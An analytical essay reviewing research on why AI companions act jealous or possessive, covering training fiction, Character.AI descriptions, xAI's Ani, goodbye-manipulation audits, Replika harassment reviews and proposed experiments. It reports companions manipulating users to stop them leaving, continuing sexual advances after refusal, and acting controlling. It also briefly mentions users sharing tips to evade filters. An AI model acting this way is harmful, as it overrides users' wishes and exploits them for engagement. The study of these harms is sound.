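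Another problem is that fiction gives mixed examples, whereas the added documents about well-behaved AIs were consistent. The love stories in a large corpus range from forced seductions to stories in which the stronger partner learns to ask. Averaging over all of them might produce a fairly considerate lover. For Rowan to be jealous by default, jealous characters would have to outnumber the others in scenes like an evening out, or post-training would have to favor them.

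### What happens to fiction after post-training

How often something appears in fiction is a poor guide to how often a model writes it. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, to write a story, without saying what it should be about, and collected 20,000 stories. Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words such as "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker". The name Elias was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

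Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source in OLMo 3's training data. The words were rare in the pretraining text and more common in the 78,958 stories used in post-training, though only 3,053 of those stories (just under 4%) contained any of them. Much of the rest was fan fiction about games and cartoons, crude humor or adult material, which the model rarely writes unprompted. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models towards the safest stories available.

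This is a reason not to infer that companions are jealous just because jealous lovers are common in novels. Post-training could nearly eliminate a common pattern. It could also make a rare one common, as it apparently did with lighthouse keepers, so a companion could often act jealous even if jealousy were rare in fiction.

Fiction can also enter a model through post-training. In the same data, about three quarters of OLMo 3's post-training stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. When people ask a chatbot for fan fiction and a developer trains a model on the result, the model learns that a love story can be a good reply. Two models whose pretraining text differed only in romance might then behave alike, because both learned romance during post-training.

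The probability example relies on a model being sensitive to the kind of text in front of it, and post-training may reduce that sensitivity. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from before post-training and three from later stages, continued human-written stories. The stories came from a public website, responses to writing prompts, and *The New Yorker*. After post-training, the continuations became more alike, whichever source the story came from.

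If the same happened with love stories, a declaration of love would change Rowan's replies less than the example predicts. But none of the three sources is a collection of romance, and continuing a story is a different task from answering a user. A company that sells romantic companions may also use post-training to reward the sensitivity to romance that a general assistant loses. Elkins also urges caution about all such results because the same model can write very different fiction depending on how people prompt and access it.

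### Experiments that vary the fiction itself

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test, though it used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words and isn't a chatbot. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT on 2 billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter self-published novels from Smashwords, the source of BookCorpus.

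The copy with novels correctly predicted 66% of missing words in other novels, against 54% for the copy without them. Surprisingly, it was also better at predicting about two dozen words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "she", "him", "want" and "know", although it did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall. When Roland and So had both copies generate sentences, the copy without novels wrote about elections and hit singles. About half of the 50 sentences from the copy with novels included dialogue. In one, a speaker promises that "when i die, you will be my wife".

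Roland and So also looked for passages from novels that became much easier for the model to predict after it trained on fiction, and took the top passage from each of 50 authors. Every passage had at least two characters, and nearly all included a man and a woman. Many showed a conflict or a turning point. In one, from the romance *The Courage to Love*, the hero clenches his jaw because he wants to argue with the heroine, then gives in and offers to bring dinner. Roland and So read this as aggression turning into protectiveness, and conclude that the model was learning how men and women exert power over each other.

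The experiment shows that novels add something to a model that an encyclopedia doesn't. It can't show that novels were necessary, because letters, forum posts or film scripts would also have taught the model about "you" and "she". Roland and So didn't count refusals, threats or jealous lines. That a passage is easier to predict also doesn't mean the model would produce it in a conversation, and BERT has no persona and wasn't post-trained as an assistant.

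Wiegmann and colleagues trained a related model on 19 million excerpts of fan fiction to help it assign content warnings, so they had no reason to examine how it would talk to anyone. Nobody appears to have varied the amount of romance or fan fiction in a chat model's training text and measured how the model treats users.

Such an experiment now looks affordable. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, but they also got large effects by adding half a billion tokens of new documents, roughly the length of 4,000 novels, at the end of pretraining. A researcher could train one copy of a model on that much romance fiction and another on the same amount of fiction about friends or families, so that both sets contain plenty of dialogue and emotion. A third copy could train on relationship advice forums. All three would then get the same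 post-training, which would contain no love stories.

The researcher would then count how often each model replies possessively when a user mentions an evening with friends. If the true rates were 11% and 2%, as in the example, about 120 separate chats with each model would detect the difference roughly 80% of the time. The researcher would also need to train several models of each kind, since two models trained on the same novels might still differ in how often they reply possessively.

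## The partners that users and companies ask for

A companion may be jealous simply because someone wrote that into its description. Most of the descriptions that users write on Character.AI are public, so researchers can count how many involve possessive or violent partners. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million descriptions between April and August 2025, the largest collection of its kind.

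### Character descriptions on Character.AI

Someone who creates a character must give it a name and an opening message. They can add a tagline, a short description, and up to 32,000 characters of instructions on how it should behave. Kieserman and colleagues treated all of this text as the character's description and coded the descriptions in two samples. The popular sample combined the 1,000 English-language characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, for a total of 1,468 after removing duplicates. The other sample was 1,000 English-language characters chosen at random.

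| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

All four differences are much larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. The popular characters also account for far more of what people read. The median popular character had 28.8 million message exchanges, compared with 796 for the median random one.

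The category closest to possessiveness is unhealthy attachment, which covers controlling or coercive behavior and words such as "jealous", "obsessive" and "overprotective". One character in this category never lets the user leave the apartment. The violence category includes violence towards anyone, characters who would kill to protect the user, and occupations such as serial killer, so the 22% is not the share of characters who abuse the user.

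Some descriptions closely resemble romance novel plots. In one, the character is abusive and doesn't love the user, who finds a way to make him fall in love. Most of the favourite novels in the 2016 survey of romance readers also had a heroine who made an unfeeling man feel something. Members of the mafia or other crime groups appear in 8% of popular descriptions and 3% of random ones, and a character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had 134 million message exchanges. Of the popular descriptions that indicated a gender, 87% included at least one male character.

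But the creators may not have gotten these ideas from romance novels. Characters from an existing fictional world appear in 39% of the popular descriptions and 57% of the random ones, and many come from video games and anime. Kieserman and colleagues speculate that the kidnapper characters come from romantic fantasy such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, but they did not ask creators what they had read.

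Kieserman and colleagues coded descriptions rather than conversations, so their percentages measure what creators wanted, not how the companions behaved. To check that the text reaches the model, they made 40 test characters, each with an age written in one of four fields, and asked them how old they were. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. When the researchers put different ages in different fields of another 50 characters, no field consistently determined the answer, and some characters gave an age that appeared nowhere in the text. A description therefore influences the companion, but a single line about jealousy may not determine its behavior, because everything else the creator wrote can influence it too. The researchers leave open whether a violent description always produces a violent companion.

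A description can also contain things that the person chatting never asked for. Creators can hide the longest field, which holds the behavioral instructions. Suppose a creator writes "hates it when you see other people" there, while the public tagline says only "your charming neighbour". The creator asked for the jealousy, but a stranger who picks the character did not, and cannot find out where it came from.

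### Too much sex, or too little

Kieserman and colleagues also analysed 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums used by people who chat on Character.AI. Some users complained that characters turned romantic or sexual too soon. One had complimented a character once, and it immediately proposed marriage. This user wanted a character who would fall in love, "but not right away". Others were upset by flirtation in a story about a family, or by a description of sexual coercion they had not asked for. One user guessed that the company had trained its model on dubcon fan fiction.

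The opposite complaint was far more common. Users said that the company's filters blocked even kissing and cuddling, cut replies off halfway, and made characters dull and passive. Some exchanged tips for getting around the filters. One found it odd that the characters could still make degrading remarks about people's gender or disabilities.

The posts can't show how many users hold either view, because people tend to post when something has gone wrong. The two complaints are also compatible, since someone can want a sexual story and still want to decide when it becomes sexual. A filter that blocks a kiss and a character that proposes after one compliment both take that decision away from the user. A user who chooses a flirtatious character has asked for flirting but hasn't agreed to whatever usually comes next in a romance.

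Users disagreed about who was responsible when a character misbehaved. Some blamed the company, some blamed inexperienced creators, and some asked the person complaining what they had done to provoke it. One user was deliberately teaching characters that relationships "aren't always just happy and lovey". If that user's companion later starts an argument, the behavior is at least partly what the user requested.

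### Fiction requests to ChatGPT

People also ask general assistants for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, the collection that later supplied many of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 on a free website that ran the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Users agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

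Gupta and colleagues used another model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction in the first three exchanges of each conversation. It classified 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as including such requests. Of these, 49% involved fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit. These categories overlap.

The researchers checked the model's labels against their own on 300 conversations. The model identified fiction very accurately, but it found only 69% of the explicit conversations, and 84% of its explicit labels were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the explicit share to about a third. This estimate is rough because a sample of 300 contains few explicit conversations.

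Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The whole dataset has an estimated 10,082 users, so at most about 200 people account for about 156,000 conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

Among the ten most prolific users, about 85% of requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. The most prolific user started nearly the same piece of fan fiction thousands of times over several months. Some of these users may have disliked the result and tried again, while others may have enjoyed seeing the same story turn out differently, but there is no way to tell which from the logs.

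WildChat's users are not typical either. They found the chatbot on Hugging Face, so they probably know more about AI than most people. They also didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with requests they preferred to keep private. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how much fiction ChatGPT users overall ask for, but it is better evidence that some people want a great deal of it.

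The requests are often detailed, and the median first message is 103 words long. One user asked for a scene in which a couple from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil, arrogant and "extremely overprotective" of each other. GPT-4 supplied a setting from the game, the couple's friends and the dialogue. Gupta and colleagues compare prompts like this to searching a fan fiction site by its tags. But a tag such as "Possessive Behavior" on AO3 describes a story someone has already written, while the same words in a prompt are an instruction to the model.

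These conversations provide little direct evidence about companions. The researchers classed role-play as fiction but did not report it separately, and they did not measure how often characters were jealous or coercive. In addition, someone who asks for a scene about an overprotective couple is asking only to read about them, while a user who asks a companion for such a scene is also asking to be treated that way, because the user is one of the characters.

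Developers have since trained models on WildChat, so a couple of hundred people with unusual tastes could strongly influence the fiction in a training set, though not necessarily the stories a model writes unprompted.

### Ani, a jealous companion by design

Companies also design possessive partners. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion in its chatbot Grok. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, a trade-press report from the launch, quoted xAI instructions that described Ani as "codependent". According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, users unlock more sexual content as they progress through "levels" of conversation.

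Grok's website accidentally exposed more of the instructions, including the text behind Ani and several other characters, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) dates the incident to August 2025. The Washington Post later obtained and verified source code from the site. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes the lines in which xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and added "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "you are possessive of the user".

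xAI seems to have wanted these traits because it wanted people to keep talking. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend in conversation with Grok. The instructions for xAI's other companions had the same aim. One told the companion to leave users "wanting more right now", and another suggested a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. This is close to the incentive that Muldoon and Parke describe, in which a company profits from a user's dependence. But nothing that the Post published shows that jealousy made people stay longer, and it may have driven some of them away.

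Ani's instructions also mention fiction, telling Ani not to be afraid to "go full Literotica", after a website where amateurs publish erotic stories. xAI based another companion, a man called Valentine, more directly on a romance novel. NBC News' *Musk leans into raunchy Grok 'companions,' teasing new '50 Shades' inspired bot* covers the announcement of Valentine. The company chose to give him a pattern from popular romance, so there is no need to suppose that the model would have behaved like Christian Grey by default.

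Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts representing teenagers. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that Grok's companions acted possessively, compared themselves with the user's real friends, and presented themselves as more trustworthy than the people in the user's life.

We would expect this behavior if Ani's instructions worked, but that doesn't prove the instructions caused it. The testers don't report how often it happened or which companions did it, and xAI could have rewritten the instructions after the leak. A better test would compare the same model's replies with and without the lines about jealousy.

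Ani was still available in January 2026, when Common Sense Media finished testing. That seems to be the latest firm evidence of its status, and it is unclear whether its current instructions still call for jealousy. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, but the business reasons for offering a character like Ani probably remain. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The share of users could be smaller, because a few heavy users could account for much of the sexual traffic, as they did in WildChat.

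xAI specified Ani's jealousy, so it isn't part of the relational default. But someone who chose Ani for the artwork and was reproached for an evening out hadn't asked for that any more than Rowan's user had.

### What popularity measures

The share of characters with an unhealthy attachment is twice as high in the popular sample as in the random one. It is tempting to conclude that users prefer possessive partners. But a character's message count depends on three things:

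messages = people who see the character × share who start a chat × messages per person

An app's ranking affects how many people see a character, and curiosity affects how many of them start a chat. Only the last number says much about whether people like what they find. Some invented figures show how these can be confused:

| Character | People who see it | Share who start a chat | Messages per person | Total messages |
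|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous, near the top of the app | 10 million | 10% | 20 | 20 million |
| Easygoing, further down | 1 million | 10% | 20 | 2 million |
| Jealous, mostly tried once | 1 million | 40% | 5 | 2 million |
| Easygoing, with devoted users | 1 million | 4% | 50 | 2 million |

The jealous character at the top has ten times as many messages as the easygoing one below it, although people who see them respond to both in exactly the same way. The last three characters have the same total number of messages, but for different reasons.

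The ranking probably matters on Character.AI, though nobody outside the company seems to have measured how much. Kieserman and colleagues found that characters on the company's curated list had a median of about 20,000 message exchanges, compared with 469 for other characters. Being listed may have made them popular, or the company may have chosen characters that were already popular. The researchers did not study how users find characters, but they recommend that someone do so.

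A ranking alone can't easily explain why possessive characters are twice as common at the top, unless the company favored them from the start. But if the app promotes whatever is already popular, a slight early advantage can grow into a large one, so the doubling could reflect only a modest preference for these characters among users.

Upvotes are a somewhat better sign of approval, since a user has to decide to give one. But they have the same weakness, because people can only upvote characters they have come across. Across the full collection, characters with more upvotes also tended to have more messages (a correlation of 0.72).

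Even long conversations don't establish that a person would stand by their preference after thinking about it. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 posts in which people discussed feeling addicted to Character.AI. One user had been averaging almost seven hours a day, believing it would cure loneliness, but came to think it was making the loneliness worse. Others defended their use, including one who said it had helped them move away from more harmful addictions. A character's message count would include messages from both kinds of user without distinguishing between them.

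People may also like a possessive character as fiction without wanting a possessive partner. A user who role-plays escaping from a mafia boss, for example, may enjoy the escape. When the researchers collected their data, Character.AI still admitted users from the age of 13, and school settings were more common among popular characters (20%) than random ones (14%), so the favourites on an adults-only service might be different.

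To distinguish between these explanations, the company could write pairs of characters that differ only in whether they are jealous, show each version to the same number of randomly chosen adults, and record who comes back a week later. It could then ask those people whether they would keep the jealousy if they could switch it off. The return rates would measure appeal without the effect of ranking, and the answers would come closer to showing a considered preference.

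### How much jealousy demand can explain

AI companions may act jealous because people ask for jealous characters. People find characters they like in love stories, games and anime and put them into companion descriptions, and the model then plays those characters. This could happen even with a model that is never jealous unless someone asks.

The overall rate of jealous replies on a service combines requested and unrequested jealousy. If J is a jealous reply to a user who mentions an evening with friends, then

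P(J) = P(requested) × P(J | requested) + P(not requested) × P(J | not requested)

Suppose that 18% of chats are with characters whose descriptions call for jealousy, borrowing the figure for unhealthy attachment in popular characters. Suppose also that those characters reply jealously 60% of the time and all others 2% of the time. Both of these rates are invented. The overall rate is then

0.18 × 0.60 + 0.82 × 0.02 ≈ 0.12

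or about 12%, and requests account for almost nine tenths of it. Eliminating the default entirely would lower the rate only to about 11%. A collection of jealous messages from Character.AI would therefore be weak evidence about the default unless it came with the characters' full descriptions.

The link from fiction to these requests is plausible but incomplete. The descriptions share plots and character types with romance novels, and half of WildChat's fiction requests involve fan fiction. Valentine is the clearest case because his source is known, unlike those of most characters. Creators may also have drawn on other creators' popular characters or on people they have dated.

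The training text still matters when users and companies ask for a particular kind of partner. "Go full Literotica" works only if the model has already learned what people publish there. A shorter request leaves more of the character's behavior to the model, so a two-word description explains a particular jealous reply much less well than a page of instructions about jealousy does.

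## Jealousy and pressure that nobody asked for

No published study seems to have measured a companion's relational default directly, by counting possessive replies across many new chats that use a plain character description. The closest evidence comes from how companions respond to goodbyes, which are a good test because a user who says goodbye is asking only to leave.

### How companions answer a goodbye

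In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to the farewell from each app and counted a reply as manipulative if it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, tempted the user with a reason to stay, implied that the companion would suffer, demanded a response, ignored the goodbye, or described restraining the user.

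| App | How each conversation began | Manipulative answers |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | A popular character | 59% |
| Talkie | A popular character | 57% |
| Replika | A new user profile | 31% |
| Character.AI | A popular character | 26.5% |
| Chai | A new conversation | 13.5% |
| Flourish | A new conversation | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose).

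The figure also mixes mild replies with alarming ones. About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving early, and "You're leaving already?" is something a friend might well say. The two tactics closest to possessiveness were rarer. In about 8% of all answers from the five apps, companions implied that leaving would hurt them, and in about 5% they described restraining the user, for instance by grabbing an arm.

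Creators may have wanted their characters to give some of these answers. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, found an "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend" among the top results for "boyfriend" on Character.AI. Of the popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues coded, 18% had an unhealthy attachment. If the same share of characters in the goodbye study had one, and all of them answered manipulatively, they would account for about two thirds of Character.AI's 26.5% rate of manipulative answers, and the rest would need another source.

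Replika's 31% is stronger evidence, because the researchers created a new profile for every conversation and didn't ask for a jealous character. Four exchanges are also too few for a habit to build up. But Luka may have instructed or trained Replika to hold on to its users, so the behavior may not strictly be a default.

Most conversations also end without a goodbye. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations.

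### Years of complaints about Replika

Replika has the longest record of complaints, though the complaints concern models now several generations old. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of conversations that users had posted on the Reddit forum r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023. They sorted the harmful behavior in 35,390 excerpts into 13 categories, coding 2,000 by hand and using GPT-4o for the rest.

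Control appeared in 639 excerpts (1.8%). When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Manipulation appeared in 365 (1.0%). That category includes jealousy about the user's human relationships, deception, and nagging the user to buy things, so jealousy alone must be rarer. Sexual misconduct, which includes advances towards users who had said no, was more common, at 1,678 excerpts (4.7%).

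These percentages describe what people chose to post, and people post what shocks or amuses them. A screenshot also cuts off whatever came before it, so the user may have invited the behavior earlier. Zhang and colleagues distinguish harm that Replika started from harm that the user started, but they give examples rather than counts. GPT-4o probably found too much harm, since the human coders found some in 23% of their random sample, compared with 29% for the full set.

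Customer reviews are better evidence that the behavior was unwanted. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023 and found 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the app. In 177 of these, Replika had continued after the user objected. In 85, users said the app's controls had failed, including down-voting a reply, typing "stop" and choosing a relationship setting. Replika flirted with one reviewer even though they had set it to be a brother to prevent this.

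Someone who chooses a brother as their AI companion has asked for a relationship without romance, so the user's request can't explain that case. It is unclear how often this happened. Only 0.5% of the reviews made this kind of complaint, but most users never write a review. The researchers may also have missed some complaints, since they used GPT-3.5 to find them and checked only the ones it flagged.

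The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's product decisions mattered. Complaints rose in September 2022, when Luka let Replika's avatars send selfies. They peaked that December, at just under 3% of the month's reviews, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Early in 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, Luka restricted the app's sexual features, and complaints fell sharply. Love stories in the training text can't easily explain this rise and fall, because a new selfie feature doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining. In 93 reviews, the advances came with an offer of a paid subscription.

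Luka had also tuned its model on user feedback by August 2021, which could have taught Replika to keep flirting with people who hated it. If most of the people who rated replies enjoyed flirting, tuning on their ratings would have made Replika more likely to flirt with everyone, including the user who wanted a brother. This is a guess, and Luka would have to publish the ratings for anyone to check it.

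### Newer models under pressure

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 13 categories to test ten models, several of them from 2026. They generated 1,300 situations, each with a user, a matching companion and one harmful behavior to look for. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for that behavior. The tested model saw only its character description and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the tested model had shown the harmful behavior.

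On average the models failed in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. This doesn't show that companions get worse as a conversation goes on, because seven turns also give a model seven chances to fail. If each turn carried a separate 9.8% risk, the seven-turn rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)⁷ ≈ 0.51

or 51%, well above the actual figure.

At seven turns, GPT-4o mini, from 2024, failed 49.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so an older model is a poor guide to how a current one behaves. Age isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-32B, from 2025, had the highest failure rate, at 57.9%.

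Liao and colleagues report that even the safest models had trouble with disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. But their overall rates cover everything from self-harm to misinformation, so they don't show how often companions act jealous. And because the simulated user was pushing for bad behavior, the test measures how easily a companion gives in, which may have little to do with how it acts when the user isn't pushing.

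*Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (van der Velden, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used gentler prompts. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini on 124 messages about companionship, with one added line about the user and no partner's role assigned to the models. When that line described how the user felt offline, it affected how much Gemini tried to keep the conversation going and suggested that AI company was better than human company. The thesis contradicts itself about whether Gemini did this more with a user who felt fine offline or one who felt distressed. GPT-5.4-mini's behavior hardly changed.

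Some users describe possessive companions. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman says her companion told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract looks, and mentioned suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another says hers accused her of cheating and made her explain herself over and over. The first companion was a user-made character based on a book character with a mental illness. Its jealousy could have come from the character's description, from the book if the model had trained on it, or from neither.

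### What each explanation predicts

Jealousy that the user didn't request could come from love stories, from instructions that the user can't see, or from tuning that rewards engagement or agreement. Each source should leave different traces:

| Source | When jealousy appears | After the user says no | If the training text had no romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | When a rival or an evening out comes up, mostly in romantic chats | Often continues, as a pursuing lover does in the traditional script | Falls |
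| Requests and instructions | When the description or instructions call for it | Depends on the wording | Falls only if the model can no longer play the part |
| Tuning for engagement | When the user is about to leave, even if the companion is just a friend | Continues if that keeps people typing | Hardly changes |
| Tuning for agreement | When the user seems to want it | Stops | Hardly changes |

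Experiments support one part of the engagement explanation, that clinging gets people to send more messages. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye, to which it gave one of six prepared replies. After a friendly goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When the companion described grabbing their arm and told them they weren't going, they sent 1.59. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.60.

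Curiosity explained much of why people kept chatting after "one more thing", while anger made them answer back after the pushier replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the chats that had continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

A company that rewards a companion for the number of messages could therefore train it to cling without intending to. But a company that wants to keep its users in the long run has a reason to avoid this. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it pleaded with the user not to leave. It was 43 when the companion said "One more thing", so that reply kept people talking without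 apparently making them more likely to quit.

In the six-app audit, pleas were more common than teasers. We would expect far more teasers than pleas if companies were tuning carefully for long-term use. The companies may be rewarding short-term activity, or the pleading may come from somewhere else.

Romance is also associated with longer conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, coded 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation lasted more than twice as long as after other messages. That fits the engagement explanation, but people in love may just talk for longer. None of the study's 28 codes covers jealousy or what the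 chatbot did after a refusal.

In the same logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too in the next three messages, as the agreement explanation predicts. These 19 users are far from typical, so the direction of the change matters more than its exact size.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) found similar mirroring in over 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and other companions shared on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. When a user wrote something sexual or violent, the chatbot played along in roughly 60% to 70% of cases and rarely refused. These shares are imprecise because GPT-4.1 did the sorting and matched the human coders only 61% of the time.

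Chu and colleagues also conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less one-sided. They recorded when each side first wrote something that a moderation program scored as extreme. For harassment, users did so 827 times in the opening turn and chatbots 679 times. Over the first four turns, the totals were 2,339 for chatbots and 1,947 for users, though many of the chatbots' messages may have been responses to harassment by users.

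A tendency to agree with users can't explain why Replika carried on after a "no", since agreeing would have meant stopping. It also doesn't easily explain the 314 excerpts in which, according to Zhang and colleagues, Replika seemed to be unfaithful, for instance by confessing to a crush on someone else. Few users would ask for that, and it seems a poor way to keep customers. It looks more like a plot from a story, or like the troubles people describe on relationship forums. These excerpts are probably the best hint of a fictional source in the Replika data, but they don't prove there was one.

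### When the user is the controlling one

An agreeable companion that is never possessive might still take part in a coercive relationship by submitting to the user's control. Suppose a user tells a companion named Rowan, "You don't talk to anyone but me, and you apologise when I'm angry," and Rowan replies, "Of course. I'm sorry." A researcher who counted only jealous replies would record no problem in this exchange.

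Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, tested something close to this on five models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which are now old. They told each model to act as the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, and compared it with the same model given no role. Then they described situations and asked whether each was controlling. In one, the user says the model apologises even when it has done nothing wrong. The correct answer was always yes, but the user sometimes hinted at the right answer and sometimes at the wrong one.

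The researchers measured how far the hints swayed the model:

influence = accuracy with a correct hint − accuracy with a wrong hint

score = (influence with a role ÷ influence without a role) − 1

If the gap in accuracy is 10 percentage points without a role and 30 points when the model plays a husband, the score is 2. A score of zero means the role makes no difference.

On controlling behavior, the Llama 3 models were easier to sway in every kind of partner role than without one, and they were by far the easiest to sway in male roles. Grogan and colleagues conclude that an AI boyfriend or husband may be more submissive and more open to abuse. This counts against a simple version of the fiction explanation, in which a model told to play a boyfriend would copy the domineering heroes of romance novels. But the models could have learned a different stereotype, that a woman can't really control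 a man. Models in male roles were much harder to sway when the user was also male, which fits that explanation.

The result is fragile, though. The Llama 2 models showed the opposite pattern, and one of them left almost 90% of the parallel questions about abuse unanswered. The score is also a ratio, so it can be large just because the model without a role was hardly swayed. A model that gives the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question might also still object if a user forbade it to talk to other people.

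Newer evidence on giving in to the user comes from general assistants. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 failed to refuse prompts that varied the relationship, the behavior and the history of consent. When consent was explicitly withdrawn in the prompt, Claude failed to refuse 0.8% of the time and ChatGPT 10.5%. ChatGPT's rate was almost the same, 10.0%, when consent had depended on the situation, so explicit withdrawal seems to have made little difference to its responses. These figures measure how an assistant answers a user's prompt, and they don't show whether a companion would stop when the user says no to it.

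### A test that would separate the explanations

A good test would use an open model, such as OLMo 3, whose pretrained and final tuned versions are both available. Both versions would continue the same transcripts, in which a character named Rowan is the user's boyfriend of two years, their flatmate of two years, or an assistant with no relationship to them.

The flatmate version of Rowan is the platonic control. Both the flatmate and the boyfriend spend evenings with the user, so either could say "I thought tonight was ours." If the boyfriend says it more often, the romance is responsible, not just the familiarity.

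The user would then mention an evening with friends or a dentist's appointment, or say goodbye. Jealousy learned from stories should appear mostly in response to the evening with friends, while jealousy from tuning for engagement should also appear in response to the dentist's appointment.

Other conversations would test how Rowan responds to refusal. The user might agree to a role-played kiss, change their mind, and say no again if Rowan persists. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to an assigned role, has scoring rules that would suit this. Its fantasy villain stays in character during ordinary conflict but has to ease off at once if the player uses a safeword, asks to stop or mentions feeling uncomfortable. Carrying on or mocking the player for stopping is a clear breach. The test proposed here wouldn't give the model such a rule, because the aim is to see what it does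 without one. A last group of conversations would reverse the roles, with the user demanding Rowan's passwords or forbidding him to see a friend.

If the pretrained model acts possessive when it plays a boyfriend and the tuned model doesn't, pretraining supplied the pattern and tuning suppressed it. If only the tuned model acts possessive, tuning brought out the behavior, though it may have drawn on a pattern from fiction. Possessiveness in the pretrained model wouldn't prove that the pattern came from novels, since the model could have learned it from other text.

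That is why the test also needs the pair of models proposed earlier, one trained on extra romance fiction and the other on as much fiction about friends and families. Researchers would then tune each copy in three ways, rewarding long conversations, high ratings from users, or neither. If J is the rate of possessive replies, the effect of romance fiction on romantic chats in particular is

D = [J(boyfriend, romance) − J(flatmate, romance)] − [J(boyfriend, no romance) − J(flatmate, no romance)]

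where "romance" and "no romance" refer to the training text. Suppose the copy trained on romance is possessive in 11% of chats as a boyfriend and 3% as a flatmate, while the other copy is possessive in 4% and 3%. Then D is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points, which would be good evidence for the fiction explanation. If tuning for long conversations instead raised all four rates to 15%, D would be zero. With about 310 chats in each of the four groups, researchers would detect a D of 7 points roughly 80% of the time.

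Researchers have done parts of this, mostly for other purposes:

| Part of the test | Closest work so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A partner's role compared with no role | Grogan and colleagues, on Llama 2 and 3 | Open conversation, and a friend's role as a control |
| The same model before and after tuning | Tice and colleagues, on AIs that seek power | A measure of jealousy or refusal |
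| Training with and without romance | Roland and So, on BERT | A chat model |
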